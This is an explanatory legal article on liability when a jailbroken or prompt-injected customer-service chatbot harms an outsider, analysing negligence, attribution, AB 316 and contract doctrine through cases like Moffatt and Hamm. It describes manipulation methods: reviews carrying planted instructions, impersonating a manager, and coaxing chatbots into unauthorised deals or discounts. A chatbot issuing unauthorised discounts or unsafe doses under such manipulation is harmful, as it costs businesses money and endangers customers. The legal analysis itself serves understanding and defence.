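# Liability when a manipulated customer-service chatbot harms a third party

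## The parties, the manipulation and the ways an outsider is harmed

A customer-service chatbot answers customers in ordinary language on a company's website or app. Newer ones run on a large language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text to continue whatever text it receives. Businesses restrict what these chatbots may say or grant, but people sometimes manipulate them into breaking the restrictions. If the result injures someone who took no part in the manipulation, or costs that person money, a court may have to decide which of several companies and individuals pays. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary of English law by Whittaker, a law firm's head of AI advisory, reports that very few cases about AI liability have reached the courts. Lawyers therefore reason mostly from older rules on careless conduct, defective products and broken promises.

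### Four parties, and a machine that nobody can sue

The model provider is the company that trains a language model and licenses access to it. The deployer is the business that offers its customers an assistant built on that model. The attacker deliberately manipulates the assistant, for gain, out of malice or for amusement. The third party is a person who took no part in the manipulation but is harmed by the manipulated assistant.

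Real supply chains are often longer. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, lists seven steps between collecting training data and monitoring the finished system. A different company may carry out each step, possibly in a different country. A shop might buy its assistant from a software firm that adapted another company's model using a third company's data. The Law Commission thinks existing law may be able to identify who is potentially liable, but that each firm's duties are currently unclear.

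The assistant cannot be a defendant because only a legal person can sue or be sued, and AI systems are not legal persons. Legal personality is a status that legal systems confer, usually together with the ability to own property and make contracts. Human beings and companies have it, and some legal systems have also given a form of it to temples in India and a river in New Zealand.

The Law Commission discussed giving AI systems legal personality but did not propose it. Legal personality could fill gaps where no human or company is liable for a harm. However, it could also let developers avoid claims that ought to reach them, and a judgment against a chatbot is worth nothing unless the chatbot holds money to pay it. The Law Commission was not convinced that any existing system was advanced enough to justify the change. For now, a claimant has to bring the claim against a person or company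 behind the chatbot.

### Ordinary error, jailbreak and prompt injection

A chatbot can give a dangerous answer without being manipulated. Language models "hallucinate", meaning that they produce false information, and the Law Commission notes that the false answers often look highly credible. If a shopper asks an honest question about a cough medicine and the assistant invents the dose, that is an ordinary error, and any claim will be against the companies that built or deployed the assistant.

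In a jailbreak, the attacker is a user whose messages get the assistant to do something its makers or deployer have restricted. He is a party to the conversation and knows how he obtained the answer, so he can hardly complain that it misled him. An outsider is harmed only if the answer, or whatever the attacker extracted, leaves the chat.

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the assistant will read, such as a review or an email, and the assistant follows them, perhaps while serving somebody else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how language models work. The model receives the deployer's instructions and the outside material as text in a single prompt, and it predicts what comes next without any inherent distinction between instructions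 and data.

In *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a July 2026 law-firm alert, Bush and Gray also use "prompt injection" for malicious instructions that a user types straight into the tool, which they call direct injection. For questions of liability, it makes more sense to class those with jailbreaks and keep "prompt injection" for planted text, because the two routes expose different people to harm. A user who types the instructions sees the answer himself, whereas planted text can affect a customer who doesn't know it exists.

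Two leading models resisted every jailbreak tried on them in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), but no known safeguard stops every manipulation, as Rescorla (2026) acknowledges in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*.

It can be hard to tell an attacker from an honest customer. Rescorla separates misbehaviour under innocent input from misbehaviour provoked on purpose, but concedes that the categories blur. A customer may unknowingly ask for something the deployer meant to block. Assistants also sometimes refuse harmless questions, which gives honest people a reason to try again. A worried parent who rewords a question about a child's dose until the assistant answers has got round a restriction without an attacker's deliberate purpose.

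Courts may well treat these situations differently. In the leading German appellate decision on business chatbots, the court at Hamm expressly did not decide what happens when a user provokes a false answer.

### The pharmacy example

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain runs an assistant on its website using a model licensed from a model provider. The chain has restricted what the assistant may say about doses and which discounts it may grant.

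In variant A, the attacker jailbreaks the assistant into stating an unsafe dose in his own chat. He forwards the answer to his flatmate, who takes the dose and suffers an injury worth $1,000,000 in damages. The flatmate has never visited the pharmacy's site and sees only what the attacker chooses to send.

In variant B, the attacker plants text in a product review. Another shopper later asks the pharmacy's own assistant an ordinary question about the product. The assistant reads the review while preparing its reply and tells her the unsafe dose directly, and she suffers the same $1,000,000 injury.

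In Variant C, the harm is purely financial. The attacker gets the assistant to issue him an $800 voucher and sells it to a buyer who doesn't know where it came from. The buyer loses the purchase price if the pharmacy refuses the voucher, but the pharmacy bears the loss if it has to honour it.

In all three variants, the model provider and the pharmacy have a licence agreement, and the attacker may have a contract with the pharmacy if he accepted the website's terms in a way that binds him. He ordinarily has no contract with the model provider, since he used the pharmacy's site and not the provider's own service. The third party's position differs between variants.

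| Variant | Third party | Contract with the pharmacy | Contract with the attacker | Contract with the model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The flatmate | None | None covering the advice | None |
| B | The other shopper | Possibly, through a purchase or the site's terms | None | None |
| C | The voucher's buyer | Only if the voucher binds the pharmacy | Yes, the sale of the voucher | None |

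### Contract and tort

Tort is the law of civil wrongs. Unlike contractual duties, its duties apply whether or not anyone agreed to them, so an injured stranger usually has to rely on tort.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026) is a legal statement on how both apply to AI. The taskforce is an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law in technology, and a team of barristers drafted the statement. It does not bind any court (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), although Whittaker, who sat on the expert group behind it, reports that courts and practitioners have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets. The 2026 statement's scope also limits its use for the pharmacy, because it leaves out people who set out to cause harm, such as the attacker,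 and questions about how AI forms contracts, which matter a good deal to the voucher.

According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce expects companies in a supply chain to allocate losses mainly by contract. Where no relevant contract exists, negligence law will often determine who bears the loss. The pharmacy and the model provider could agree, for instance, that the pharmacy will reimburse the provider for every loss. That agreement could not by itself remove the flatmate's right to sue either company in tort, because the flatmate never agreed to it.

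The two branches also measure damages differently. Contract damages are meant to put the claimant where he would have been if the promise had been kept, while tort damages are meant to return him to where he was before the wrong. If the voucher binds the pharmacy, the person who bought it can expect $800 of value. If he instead sues the attacker in tort for deceiving him, his damages would start from the price he paid.

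### Negligence

Negligence is the tort of causing harm through carelessness. The claimant has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage, each to the civil standard of more likely than not.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to be careful towards a particular person or class of people, and it does not depend on a contract. The classic English authority is *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which a woman drank ginger beer from a bottle with a snail in it. The House of Lords held that the producer could owe her a duty even though she had bought nothing from it. In the pharmacy example, the duty is easiest to establish for the shopper in variant B, who put her question to the pharmacy's own assistant. The flatmate's connection to the pharmacy is less direct, and the model provider is more remote from both of them. The Law Commission sees a similar difference in medicine,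 where a clinic that uses a diagnostic AI will probably owe its patients a duty, but the position of the company that trained the underlying model is unsettled.

A defendant who foresees a risk is in breach only if it fails to take reasonable care. The Law Commission illustrates this with a household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. Even if the injury was very unlikely, it may be legally foreseeable, since the robot moves in the same rooms as the child. But a maker that took all reasonable precautions has not been negligent. By the same reasoning, the pharmacy may know that someone could tamper with its reviews and still not be liable in negligence if its safeguards were reasonable.

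Causation has a factual and a legal side. On the factual side, courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's breach. The conduct of several people can meet that test at once. Suppose the pharmacy carelessly let its assistant draw on unchecked reviews. The shopper in variant B would have escaped injury if the pharmacy had been careful, and also if the attacker had left the reviews alone, so the conduct of both meets the test. The test is harder to apply when nobody can work out why the assistant answered as it did, because the claimant then struggles to show what difference more care would have made.

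Legal causation requires harm of a reasonably foreseeable kind. It can also fail because of an intervening act, a later act by someone else that may end an earlier wrongdoer's responsibility. American lawyers call the act a superseding cause if it does end that responsibility. The attacker's conduct is the obvious candidate for an intervening act in every variant, though the timing differs. In variant A, he forwards the dose after the assistant produces it. In variant B, he finishes before the shopper arrives, and the assistant's answer is the last step before she takes the medicine.

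The last element is damage, which in A and B is a bodily injury. The buyer in variant C has lost only money, and courts in common-law countries are much slower to compensate purely financial loss in negligence. Without damage the claim fails, however bad the conduct. A shopper who reads a planted dose, recognises it as wrong and never takes it therefore has no injury on which to base a negligence claim. By contrast, a court can punish an attempt to manipulate its own proceedings even if the attempt fails. Bush and Gray describe a case from May 2026 in which a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers R$84,000 for hiding an instruction in a petition in the hope of manipulating the court's AI tool. The tool had detected and blocked the text, but the court held that the lawyers had breached their duty of good faith the moment they inserted it.

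### Strict and vicarious liability

Strict liability doesn't require proof of carelessness. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes two American forms. Under products liability, a commercial seller is liable for injuries from the foreseeable use of a product that is defective in its design, manufacture or accompanying information. A separate doctrine covers abnormally dangerous activities, which are unusual and carry a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care. A website assistant seems much more likely to count as a product than as an abnormally dangerous activity.

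England also has strict product liability, under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. But Whittaker reports that the taskforce thinks a purely software AI system is unlikely to count as "goods" under the Act, and the Law Commission is reviewing the point. Unless that changes, the injured shopper in England would probably have to prove fault or find a contract to rely on. Otherwise she would bear the harm herself, since Freshfields quotes the taskforce as saying that "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

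Vicarious liability makes one person legally responsible for a wrong that another person committed. Typically, an employer must pay for harm caused by an employee's carelessness at work, even if the employer was not careless. The taskforce rejects treating the assistant as the pharmacy's employee under English law. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a wrong for which the pharmacy would be vicariously liable. LawAI, however, thinks American courts could plausibly extend the employer's rule to AI agents acting for their designers or users.

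The pharmacy can be vicariously liable in the ordinary way for an employee who carelessly connected unchecked reviews to the assistant. Under attribution, a court instead treats the assistant's statement as the pharmacy's own, and the claimant does not have to find a careless employee.

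## Whether the business answers for what its chatbot says

A court first asks whether the business ran the chatbot and offered it to the public as a source of information. If so, the court can treat the chatbot's statement as the business's own. That alone does not oblige the business to compensate anyone, because the claimant must still prove whatever else the claim requires. For damages in negligence, the claimant must prove, among other things, that the business was careless and that this caused a loss. For an injunction, which is an order to stop doing something, the claimant may have to prove much less.

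Two decisions, one Canadian and one German, apply attribution to business chatbots. Both concern ordinary errors in reply to ordinary questions.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website the same day. The chatbot answered that a traveller could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Its answer linked to a page where the airline ruled out the discount after travel. Moffatt bought flights there and back for $794.98 and $845.38, then applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had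 used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". This was Rivers's paraphrase, but press reports have since attributed the words to the airline, including one that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). Rivers called the submission remarkable and rejected it because the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

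Rivers then turned to negligent misrepresentation, the tort of carelessly making a false statement that someone relies on and is harmed by. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it carelessly, and that reasonable reliance on it caused a loss. Rivers found the duty in the commercial relationship between a service provider and a consumer. The airline's main answer to the allegation of carelessness was that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and so also thought Moffatt's reliance was reasonable.

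The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. Air Canada also relied on terms in its tariff but never filed them, and Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence.

The decision carries little weight as a precedent. Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* describes the tribunal as an online body for certain claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, and Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* equates it with Ontario's small claims court. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the dispute without an oral hearing. The finding of a duty takes up one sentence. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so the decision does not show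 how a court would assess the safeguards around a modern language model. Lawyers cite it anyway because they have little else to cite. Wong's *Chatbots duty of care*, which discusses the question under English law, found no other authority directly on point.

### The Hamm judgment

The German decision comes from a more senior court and contains much fuller reasoning. Aesthetify GmbH, a company in Recklinghausen that sells beauty treatments, had a chatbot on its website to answer questions and offer appointments. The company's two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. On 3 April 2025 someone asked the chatbot whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it answered yes. When asked which specialist title they held, it replied that both were specialists in aesthetic medicine. When asked simply whether they were specialists,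 it replied that they were specialists in aesthetic treatments. It ended each answer by offering an appointment. In Germany a doctor earns a specialist title through recognised further training and an examination. Neither man had completed any such training, and two of the three titles do not exist.

Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued Aesthetify for an injunction under the German Unfair Competition Act. Nobody claimed damages for an injury. In its judgment of 12 May 2026 (4 UKl 3/25), which the association has published in full, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm granted the injunction, threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and ordered Aesthetify to pay €260 for the association's warning letter. The court usually hears appeals, but it decided this case at first instance because a statute sends consumer-protection suits of this kind straight to a higher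 regional court, as the German law firm Härting explains.

The Act covers "commercial acts", defined as a person's conduct in connection with selling goods or services. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot's answers were not its conduct, because the system worked autonomously and no human had decided on any of them. The court replied that conduct includes the use of technical means. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had treated the output of an automatic contract generator as the act of the company behind it. The Hamm judges recognised that the generator had assembled passages written by people, which might distinguish it from a chatbot that works with probabilities. They thought the difference unimportant, since both programs handled each query without human involvement. The human decision came earlier, when Aesthetify and its IT contractor chose to put this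 chatbot on the site in this configuration. Under the Act, Aesthetify is responsible for the contractor too.

The court also treated Aesthetify's changes to the chatbot as evidence against the company. After the warning letter, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off and had it revised. The new version had a prompt instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a specialist doctor, and a keyword filter that removed the word from outgoing answers. After these changes, the false claims stopped. The court concluded that Aesthetify had been able to set limits for the chatbot all along and had decisive influence over how it communicated, so the chatbot was only a technical means over which the company had sufficient control. Aesthetify argued that nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, faulty training data or missing safeguards had produced the answers,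 but this made no difference.

Aesthetify also invoked the rules for businesses, such as online marketplaces, whose facilities other people use to break competition law. Such a business is liable only if it fails to take possible and reasonable precautions, and Aesthetify said it could not have foreseen the false answers. The court held that the rules did not apply because they require a separate wrongdoer, whom German law calls a third party. It found that a chatbot is not a third party and that Aesthetify had committed the infringement itself.

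Even assuming that the rules did apply, the judges found against Aesthetify. People considering cosmetic procedures obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, especially since the media have widely covered botched operations. Aesthetify knew this, since it advertised the specialist titles of other doctors on its staff. The court also expects particular care from businesses in health care. A conscientious company would have anticipated the question and realised that the chatbot might hallucinate the answer. The later fix was easy, so it was reasonable to demand it before launch.

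Finally, Aesthetify argued that the chatbot's answers could not influence customers, because customers know that chatbots make mistakes and they check what they are told. The court did not accept that customers generally think or act this way. It thought many consumers particularly trust computer-generated answers because they see machines as less prone to error than people. It added that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if it had expected customers to distrust its answers.

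The court did not decide whether a different rule applies to false answers that a user provokes by tendentious questioning, because the questions put to this chatbot were neither tendentious nor suggestive. The judgment is therefore no authority for or against holding a business responsible for an answer that an attacker extracted.

It is unclear how much of the reasoning the sentence qualifies. It comes at the end of the alternative argument about reasonable precautions. On a narrow reading, it means only that a business may not have to anticipate every loaded question, and the main holding, that a chatbot's answers are the business's own conduct, has no exception. But the sentence also closes the whole part of the judgment on whether the answers were Aesthetify's acts, and its wording covers provoked answers in general. A later court could therefore read it as leaving open whether provoked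 answers are the business's acts at all. The narrow reading fits the main holding better, because Aesthetify could instruct and filter the chatbot no matter who was asking, but a court could use the broader reading to limit that holding.

"Tendentious" and "suggestive" also describe questions much milder than a jailbreak. A worried parent who asks, "Surely a double dose is all right?" has asked a suggestive question with no bad intent. If courts accept provocation as an excuse for the business, they will have to decide whether it also applies against honest customers.

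The Hamm court gave leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. In June 2026, CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final, and no ruling by the Federal Court of Justice was known by early December.

Other German judges have reasoned similarly. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), held a search-engine operator directly liable for untrue statements about companies in its AI-generated overviews. The court treated the overviews as the operator's own content, so the operator could not use the exemptions for hosts and search engines in the EU's Digital Services Act. The claimant in such a case is the company described, which may never have typed a query. Treating the output as the operator's own can therefore help someone outside the conversation, at least when the complaint is about statements shown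 to the public. DLA Piper (2026) cites the Hamm judgment and another case as an early sign that judges will hold chatbot statements to the same standards as static content.

### The UK taskforce on false statements

England has no comparable ruling, and Wong considers it an open question whether a business owes its customers a duty of care over a chatbot's misstatements. The closest guidance is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's non-binding legal statement, published on 7 July 2026 after a public consultation. Mills & Reeve quote its warning that "nothing in it should be relied upon as being relevant to any particular circumstances", but expect it to influence judges.

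According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce thinks that a business's responsibility for its chatbot's output depends on the facts. A business could be liable if it holds the chatbot out as communicating on its behalf, or if it represents, expressly or by implication, that the chatbot's statements are true. In an example close to the pharmacy case, a business represents that the information and facilities on its website, including a chatbot, have its authority. A court would then probably treat the chatbot's statements as made by the business or on its behalf. Somebody who merely passes on text as AI-generated output, without knowledge or belief about its content, is probably not responsible for its accuracy.

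The English approach thus depends on how the business presented the chatbot, whereas the Hamm court looked mainly at control. The two approaches usually lead to the same result, but they could differ if a business labels its assistant as an experimental tool whose answers it does not endorse. In England the label might stop customers from reasonably taking the answers as the company's word, but it would not reduce the company's control over the chatbot, which was the main factor in the German case.

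Attributing a chatbot's statement to the business does not establish carelessness in England either. A language model has no state of mind, so it makes little sense to ask whether it was careless. The taskforce suggests looking instead at the careless acts that allowed the output, such as decisions in design, testing and deployment. Deceit is the tort of knowingly or recklessly making a false statement. To commit it, the business would have to know enough about what the system might represent and intend others to act on it, or be reckless about its truth. A pharmacy that tried to keep its assistant from giving unsafe doses is very unlikely to have committed deceit.

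The taskforce rejected vicarious liability for an AI tool, but its final statement leaves partly open another way to hold a business liable when it was not careless. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that some duties are "non-delegable", which means that whoever owes the duty remains liable even after handing the task to someone or something else. The statement's examples are a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely and an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. If a hospital uses AI and the AI causes the very harm that the hospital had to prevent, the hospital is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI to be used. A shopper asking a shop's website assistant about cough medicine is in a quite different position from a patient or an employee, and a court would be unlikely to extend the category that far.

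### California's bar on blaming the machine

California has addressed the "separate entity" argument by statute. The governor signed Assembly Bill 316 in October 2025 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the enacted text (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert as a defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. This covers the model provider and the pharmacy, and arguably the attacker, who also used the assistant.

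The legislators were mostly ruling out a defence that, as far as the Senate Judiciary Committee knew, had never succeeded. The committee's main example of an attempt was Air Canada's. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), described the bill as codifying the "obvious". It also denied that the bill would create strict liability or change the basis on which anyone is liable. A plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim.

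Two opponents of the bill, the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence relevant to causation, the foreseeability of the harm or the fault of others. The version before the committees in May and June had no clause on this point, but amendments of 2 September added one, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). As enacted, the section lets a defendant raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability. It also lets a defendant offer evidence of the comparative fault of any other person or entity, meaning their share of the blame for the harm.

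Those exceptions cover most of the arguments a business would want to make about a manipulated chatbot. The pharmacy may argue that a particular person caused its assistant to produce the unsafe dose, that nobody could have foreseen the method, and that this person should bear most of the blame. AB 316 bars it from arguing that the assistant produced the dose on its own, but none of these arguments depends on the machine's autonomy. The law therefore gives an injured shopper very little help against a pharmacy that can point to an attacker. It helps her more if the pharmacy does not know what went wrong, because the pharmacy cannot then defend itself by saying the AI acted on its own.

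The barred defence may be hard to distinguish from the permitted evidence. A defendant who says the model's behaviour was unforeseeable comes close to saying the model acted by itself. The Assembly committee's analysis, which predates the September amendments, quotes another committee's view that the bill was meant to rule out the argument that an AI acted unforeseeably. The enacted text, however, expressly preserves evidence of foreseeability. Courts will have to reconcile the two, perhaps by asking whether the evidence concerns the defendant's own precautions or merely shifts blame to the software.

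### Attribution after a manipulation

None of these authorities involved an attacker, so applying them to the pharmacy requires inference. The two injury variants lead to different results, mainly because a different person received the assistant's answer in each.

In variant A, the assistant gave the unsafe dose to the attacker, who knew it was false and had worked to obtain it. The answer appeared on the pharmacy's website, which might be enough to make the pharmacy responsible for it under the broad wording in *Moffatt*. But the person who relied on the answer was the flatmate, and he received it in a message from the attacker. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, on the taskforce's January 2026 draft, claims over an AI's misstatements are likely to depend on whether somebody assumed responsibility for the information and whether it was reasonable to rely on it. The pharmacy offered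 its assistant to visitors to its site, so it is difficult to see how it assumed responsibility towards someone who received a forwarded chat. The flatmate would also have to prove that the attacker had not edited the text. In Germany he would face the question that the Hamm court left open.

The flatmate has a stronger claim if he argues that the pharmacy carelessly deployed an assistant that users could get to state dangerous doses, rather than arguing about whose statement it was. This is an ordinary negligence claim, and because he suffered a bodily injury, the courts' reluctance to compensate purely financial loss does not apply. The claim then depends on what precautions the pharmacy should have taken and on the effect of the attacker's own conduct, and hardly at all on whether the statement is attributed to the pharmacy.

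Variant B is a much stronger case for attribution. The shopper received the dose as the pharmacy's own answer and knew nothing of the planted review. Her reliance was at least as reasonable as Moffatt's, and a business that installs an assistant to advise its shoppers has held it out as speaking for the business in the UK taskforce's sense. The wording of the Hamm reservation does not cover her, because it concerns answers that a user provokes by how he asks, and her question was neutral. However, the Hamm judges were probably not thinking of planted text, and another court could extend the reservation to it.

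The pharmacy might compare itself to a shop whose website a hacker has defaced. Few people would call the hacker's words the shop's own statement, and if a chatbot is treated like a static page, the same should apply to a chatbot that an outsider has hijacked. The comparison has some force, but a hacker who defaces a page replaces what the business put there, whereas the pharmacy's assistant was reading reviews and answering from them, as the pharmacy had set it up to do. The Hamm court based attribution on that sort of configuration choice.

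Control is a harder issue. Aesthetify could stop its chatbot's false claims by filtering one word, but no filter catches every planted instruction. The pharmacy could still have limited what its assistant told customers about medicine without blocking every attack, either by cutting it off from reviews or by sending every question about doses to a pharmacist. A court would therefore probably still find that the pharmacy had enough influence over those statements.

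In Germany, the pharmacy would have one argument that Aesthetify lacked. The Hamm court refused to apply the rules on separate wrongdoers because the chatbot was not a separate wrongdoer, but the attacker who planted the review plainly is. A court could treat the pharmacy like the operator of a marketplace that someone else has misused, and hold it liable only if it failed to take possible and reasonable precautions. The shopper would reply that the pharmacy's assistant, not the reviewer, told her the dose.

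Even if the chatbot's statements are attributed to the business, a shopper who sues in negligence must still prove that the business was careless. Rivers found carelessness in *Moffatt* on little evidence, against an airline that did not describe its chatbot. A pharmacy facing a $1,000,000 claim would produce the planted review, its test results and its safeguards, and would argue that the same manipulation could have succeeded against a careful business.

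## Promises and discounts obtained by manipulation

If a chatbot's words formed a contract, the business can owe what was promised even if it took every care, because the customer does not have to prove negligence. The customer must still show that they could reasonably take the words as a real commitment, which is very hard for someone who manipulated the chatbot into saying them. An innocent person who comes across the promise later sometimes has a better claim.

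### Offer and intention to be bound

A contract requires an offer, an acceptance and an intention to be legally bound. In common-law countries, each side must also give something in return. Courts judge intention by what a reasonable person in the customer's position would have understood. The company's private intention not to be bound makes no difference if the customer could not have known about it.

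A business can make offers through a machine. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) relies on two English cases for this principle. In a 1971 case about a car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by presenting the machine as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by paying. In 2007 the English High Court applied the same idea to software that issued insurance policies automatically, and held that a policy could bind an insurer that did not yet know the policy existed. The pharmacy therefore cannot refuse the $800 voucher merely because no employee saw the assistant issue it.

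The best-known attempt to extract a bargain from a chatbot was in December 2023 at Chevrolet of Watsonville, a Californian car dealership whose website assistant ran on ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, a user named Chris Bakke got the price of a 2024 Chevy Tahoe down to one dollar. The AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville* says he had manipulated the chatbot into agreeing with any statement. It replied, "That's a deal, and that's a legally binding offer – no takesies backsies." The vendor, Fullpath, shut the chatbot down and the dealership honoured none of the chatbot's offers, as DailyAI's *Chevy dealer's chatbot tricked into selling car for $1* reports, but nobody seems to have sued.

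Landymore, in *Car Dealership Disturbed When Its AI Is Caught Offering Chevys for $1*, writes that the offer was not legally binding but cites no authority. He is very probably right, because no reasonable person would have thought the dealership meant it. The low price would not by itself defeat the claim, since common-law courts do not usually ask whether a bargain is fair. In *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), the plaintiff tried to claim a Harrier fighter jet for about $700,000 after a television advertisement had shown it as a prize for seven million Pepsi points. A federal court in New York held that no objective person could have taken the advertisement as a serious offer. Bakke's position was weaker than Leonard's because he had supplied the words himself.

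According to The Decoder, another Watsonville user, Colin Fraser, sought a more plausible price by pretending to be a manager at the dealership and telling the chatbot what deal to offer. The chatbot reduced a 2020 Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and added several gifts, including a weekend at a resort. A discount of about 7% would not make an ordinary buyer suspicious, but a court would judge the offer from the position of someone who knew what Fraser knew, including that the instruction to lower the price came from him.

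### Apparent authority

A customer might argue instead that the chatbot acted as the business's agent. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent who exceeds his instructions can still bind the business if the business led the customer to reasonably believe he had the power to agree. For example, a shop assistant whose manager has secretly forbidden discounts can usually commit the shop to a modest one, because customers know only that the shop put him behind the counter.

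Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, a chatbot cannot be an agent because computer programs are treated as tools of the people who use them. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that courts should apply apparent authority anyway, and can do so without recognising AI as a legal person. The business chooses the chatbot, sets its procedures and can monitor it, whereas the customer cannot tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one. The distinction between agent and tool may not matter much in practice, because a court that treats the chatbot as a tool will still ask what the customer could reasonably believe.

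The customer's belief that the chatbot has authority must come from something the business did. An agent cannot give himself authority by claiming to have it, so the Watsonville chatbot's assurance that its offer was legally binding would not have helped Bakke. It would matter much more if the business had advertised its assistant as able to negotiate, or if the checkout accepted discount codes the assistant issued. *To get a discount from this mattress company, you have to negotiate* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes a chatbot called Nibble that bargains with online shoppers. A customer of a shop that uses such a chatbot has good reason to think it can lower a price.

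*A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant*, from dev.ua, describes a small British business whose chatbot was meant to answer questions from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m. and had worked well for over six months. The account comes from the owner's posts on a Reddit legal-advice forum in February 2026, so the customer's version is missing. According to the owner, a customer talked to the chatbot for an hour. He got it to demonstrate its skill with percentages, turned to discounts on a theoretical order and pretended to be impressed. The chatbot made up a code for 25% off and later raised the discount to 80%.

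The customer placed an order worth more than £8,000. When the website did not accept the code, he paid a deposit and typed the code into the order's comments. The owner cancelled the order and, after the customer threatened to sue, refunded the deposit. No court case is known to have followed.

The customer would probably have lost. The discount began as a calculation on a hypothetical order, few shops give 80% off to someone who simply asks, and he could tell that something was wrong when the code failed. There may also have been no contract to cancel. In *Pharmaceutical Society v Boots* (1953), the English Court of Appeal held that a shop does not make an offer by displaying goods on a shelf; the customer makes the offer at the till, and the shop can refuse it. If the same analysis applies to this website, the order with the code in its comments was the customer's offer, and the owner could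 refuse it unless he had already accepted it, for instance by an automatic confirmation.

Consumer law does not clearly change this result. In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published guidance on AI agents, which Taylor Wessing (2026) summarises as a reminder that businesses are responsible for what their agents do, even if someone else designed or provided them. So the owner could not have blamed his software supplier. But a business can be responsible for its chatbot without having to perform every bargain that a customer talks it into.

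The pharmacy's position is slightly different because it allows its assistant to grant some discounts. Suppose the assistant's internal limit is $10, and an ordinary customer who complains about a late delivery receives a $20 voucher. She can very likely enforce it, because she cannot see the limit and shops normally give such vouchers. The attacker who jailbreaks the same assistant into issuing an $800 voucher cannot claim he believed it was authorized to do so, since he had to defeat a restriction to get the voucher.

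The customer who keeps asking falls between these two. Haggling is lawful, and a buyer does not lose a bargain because he was persistent or flattering. A court would probably look at whether he had signs that the chatbot no longer reflected what the shop wanted, such as an earlier refusal or a price far below any plausible sale price. The chat log would be important evidence. Fullpath's chief executive said its logs showed the Watsonville users "were at it for hours".

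### Unilateral mistake

Even if the chat appears to contain an offer and acceptance, the business may be able to escape the contract because it made a mistake and the customer knew. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant a price per skin. The buyer could not enforce the contract, because he could not reasonably have supposed that the offer expressed the sellers' real intention. Lawyers often describe such a buyer as "snapping up" an offer. In *Digilandmall* (2005), the Singapore Court of Appeal applied the same principle to people who had ordered more than 1,600 laser printers from a website that listed them at S$66 instead of S$3,854.

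If the customer did not know of the mistake, the business usually has to keep its bargain. A 2026 incident in Toronto shows how such a mistake can happen without manipulation. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) recounts that Zack Giacomelli contacted the dealership BMW Toronto about selling back his 2021 BMW X3. A chatbot called Quinn offered him $27,162.79 by text and booked an appointment to complete the deal. An employee later phoned to withdraw the offer, explaining that the chatbot had confused the balance of his car loan with the purchase price.

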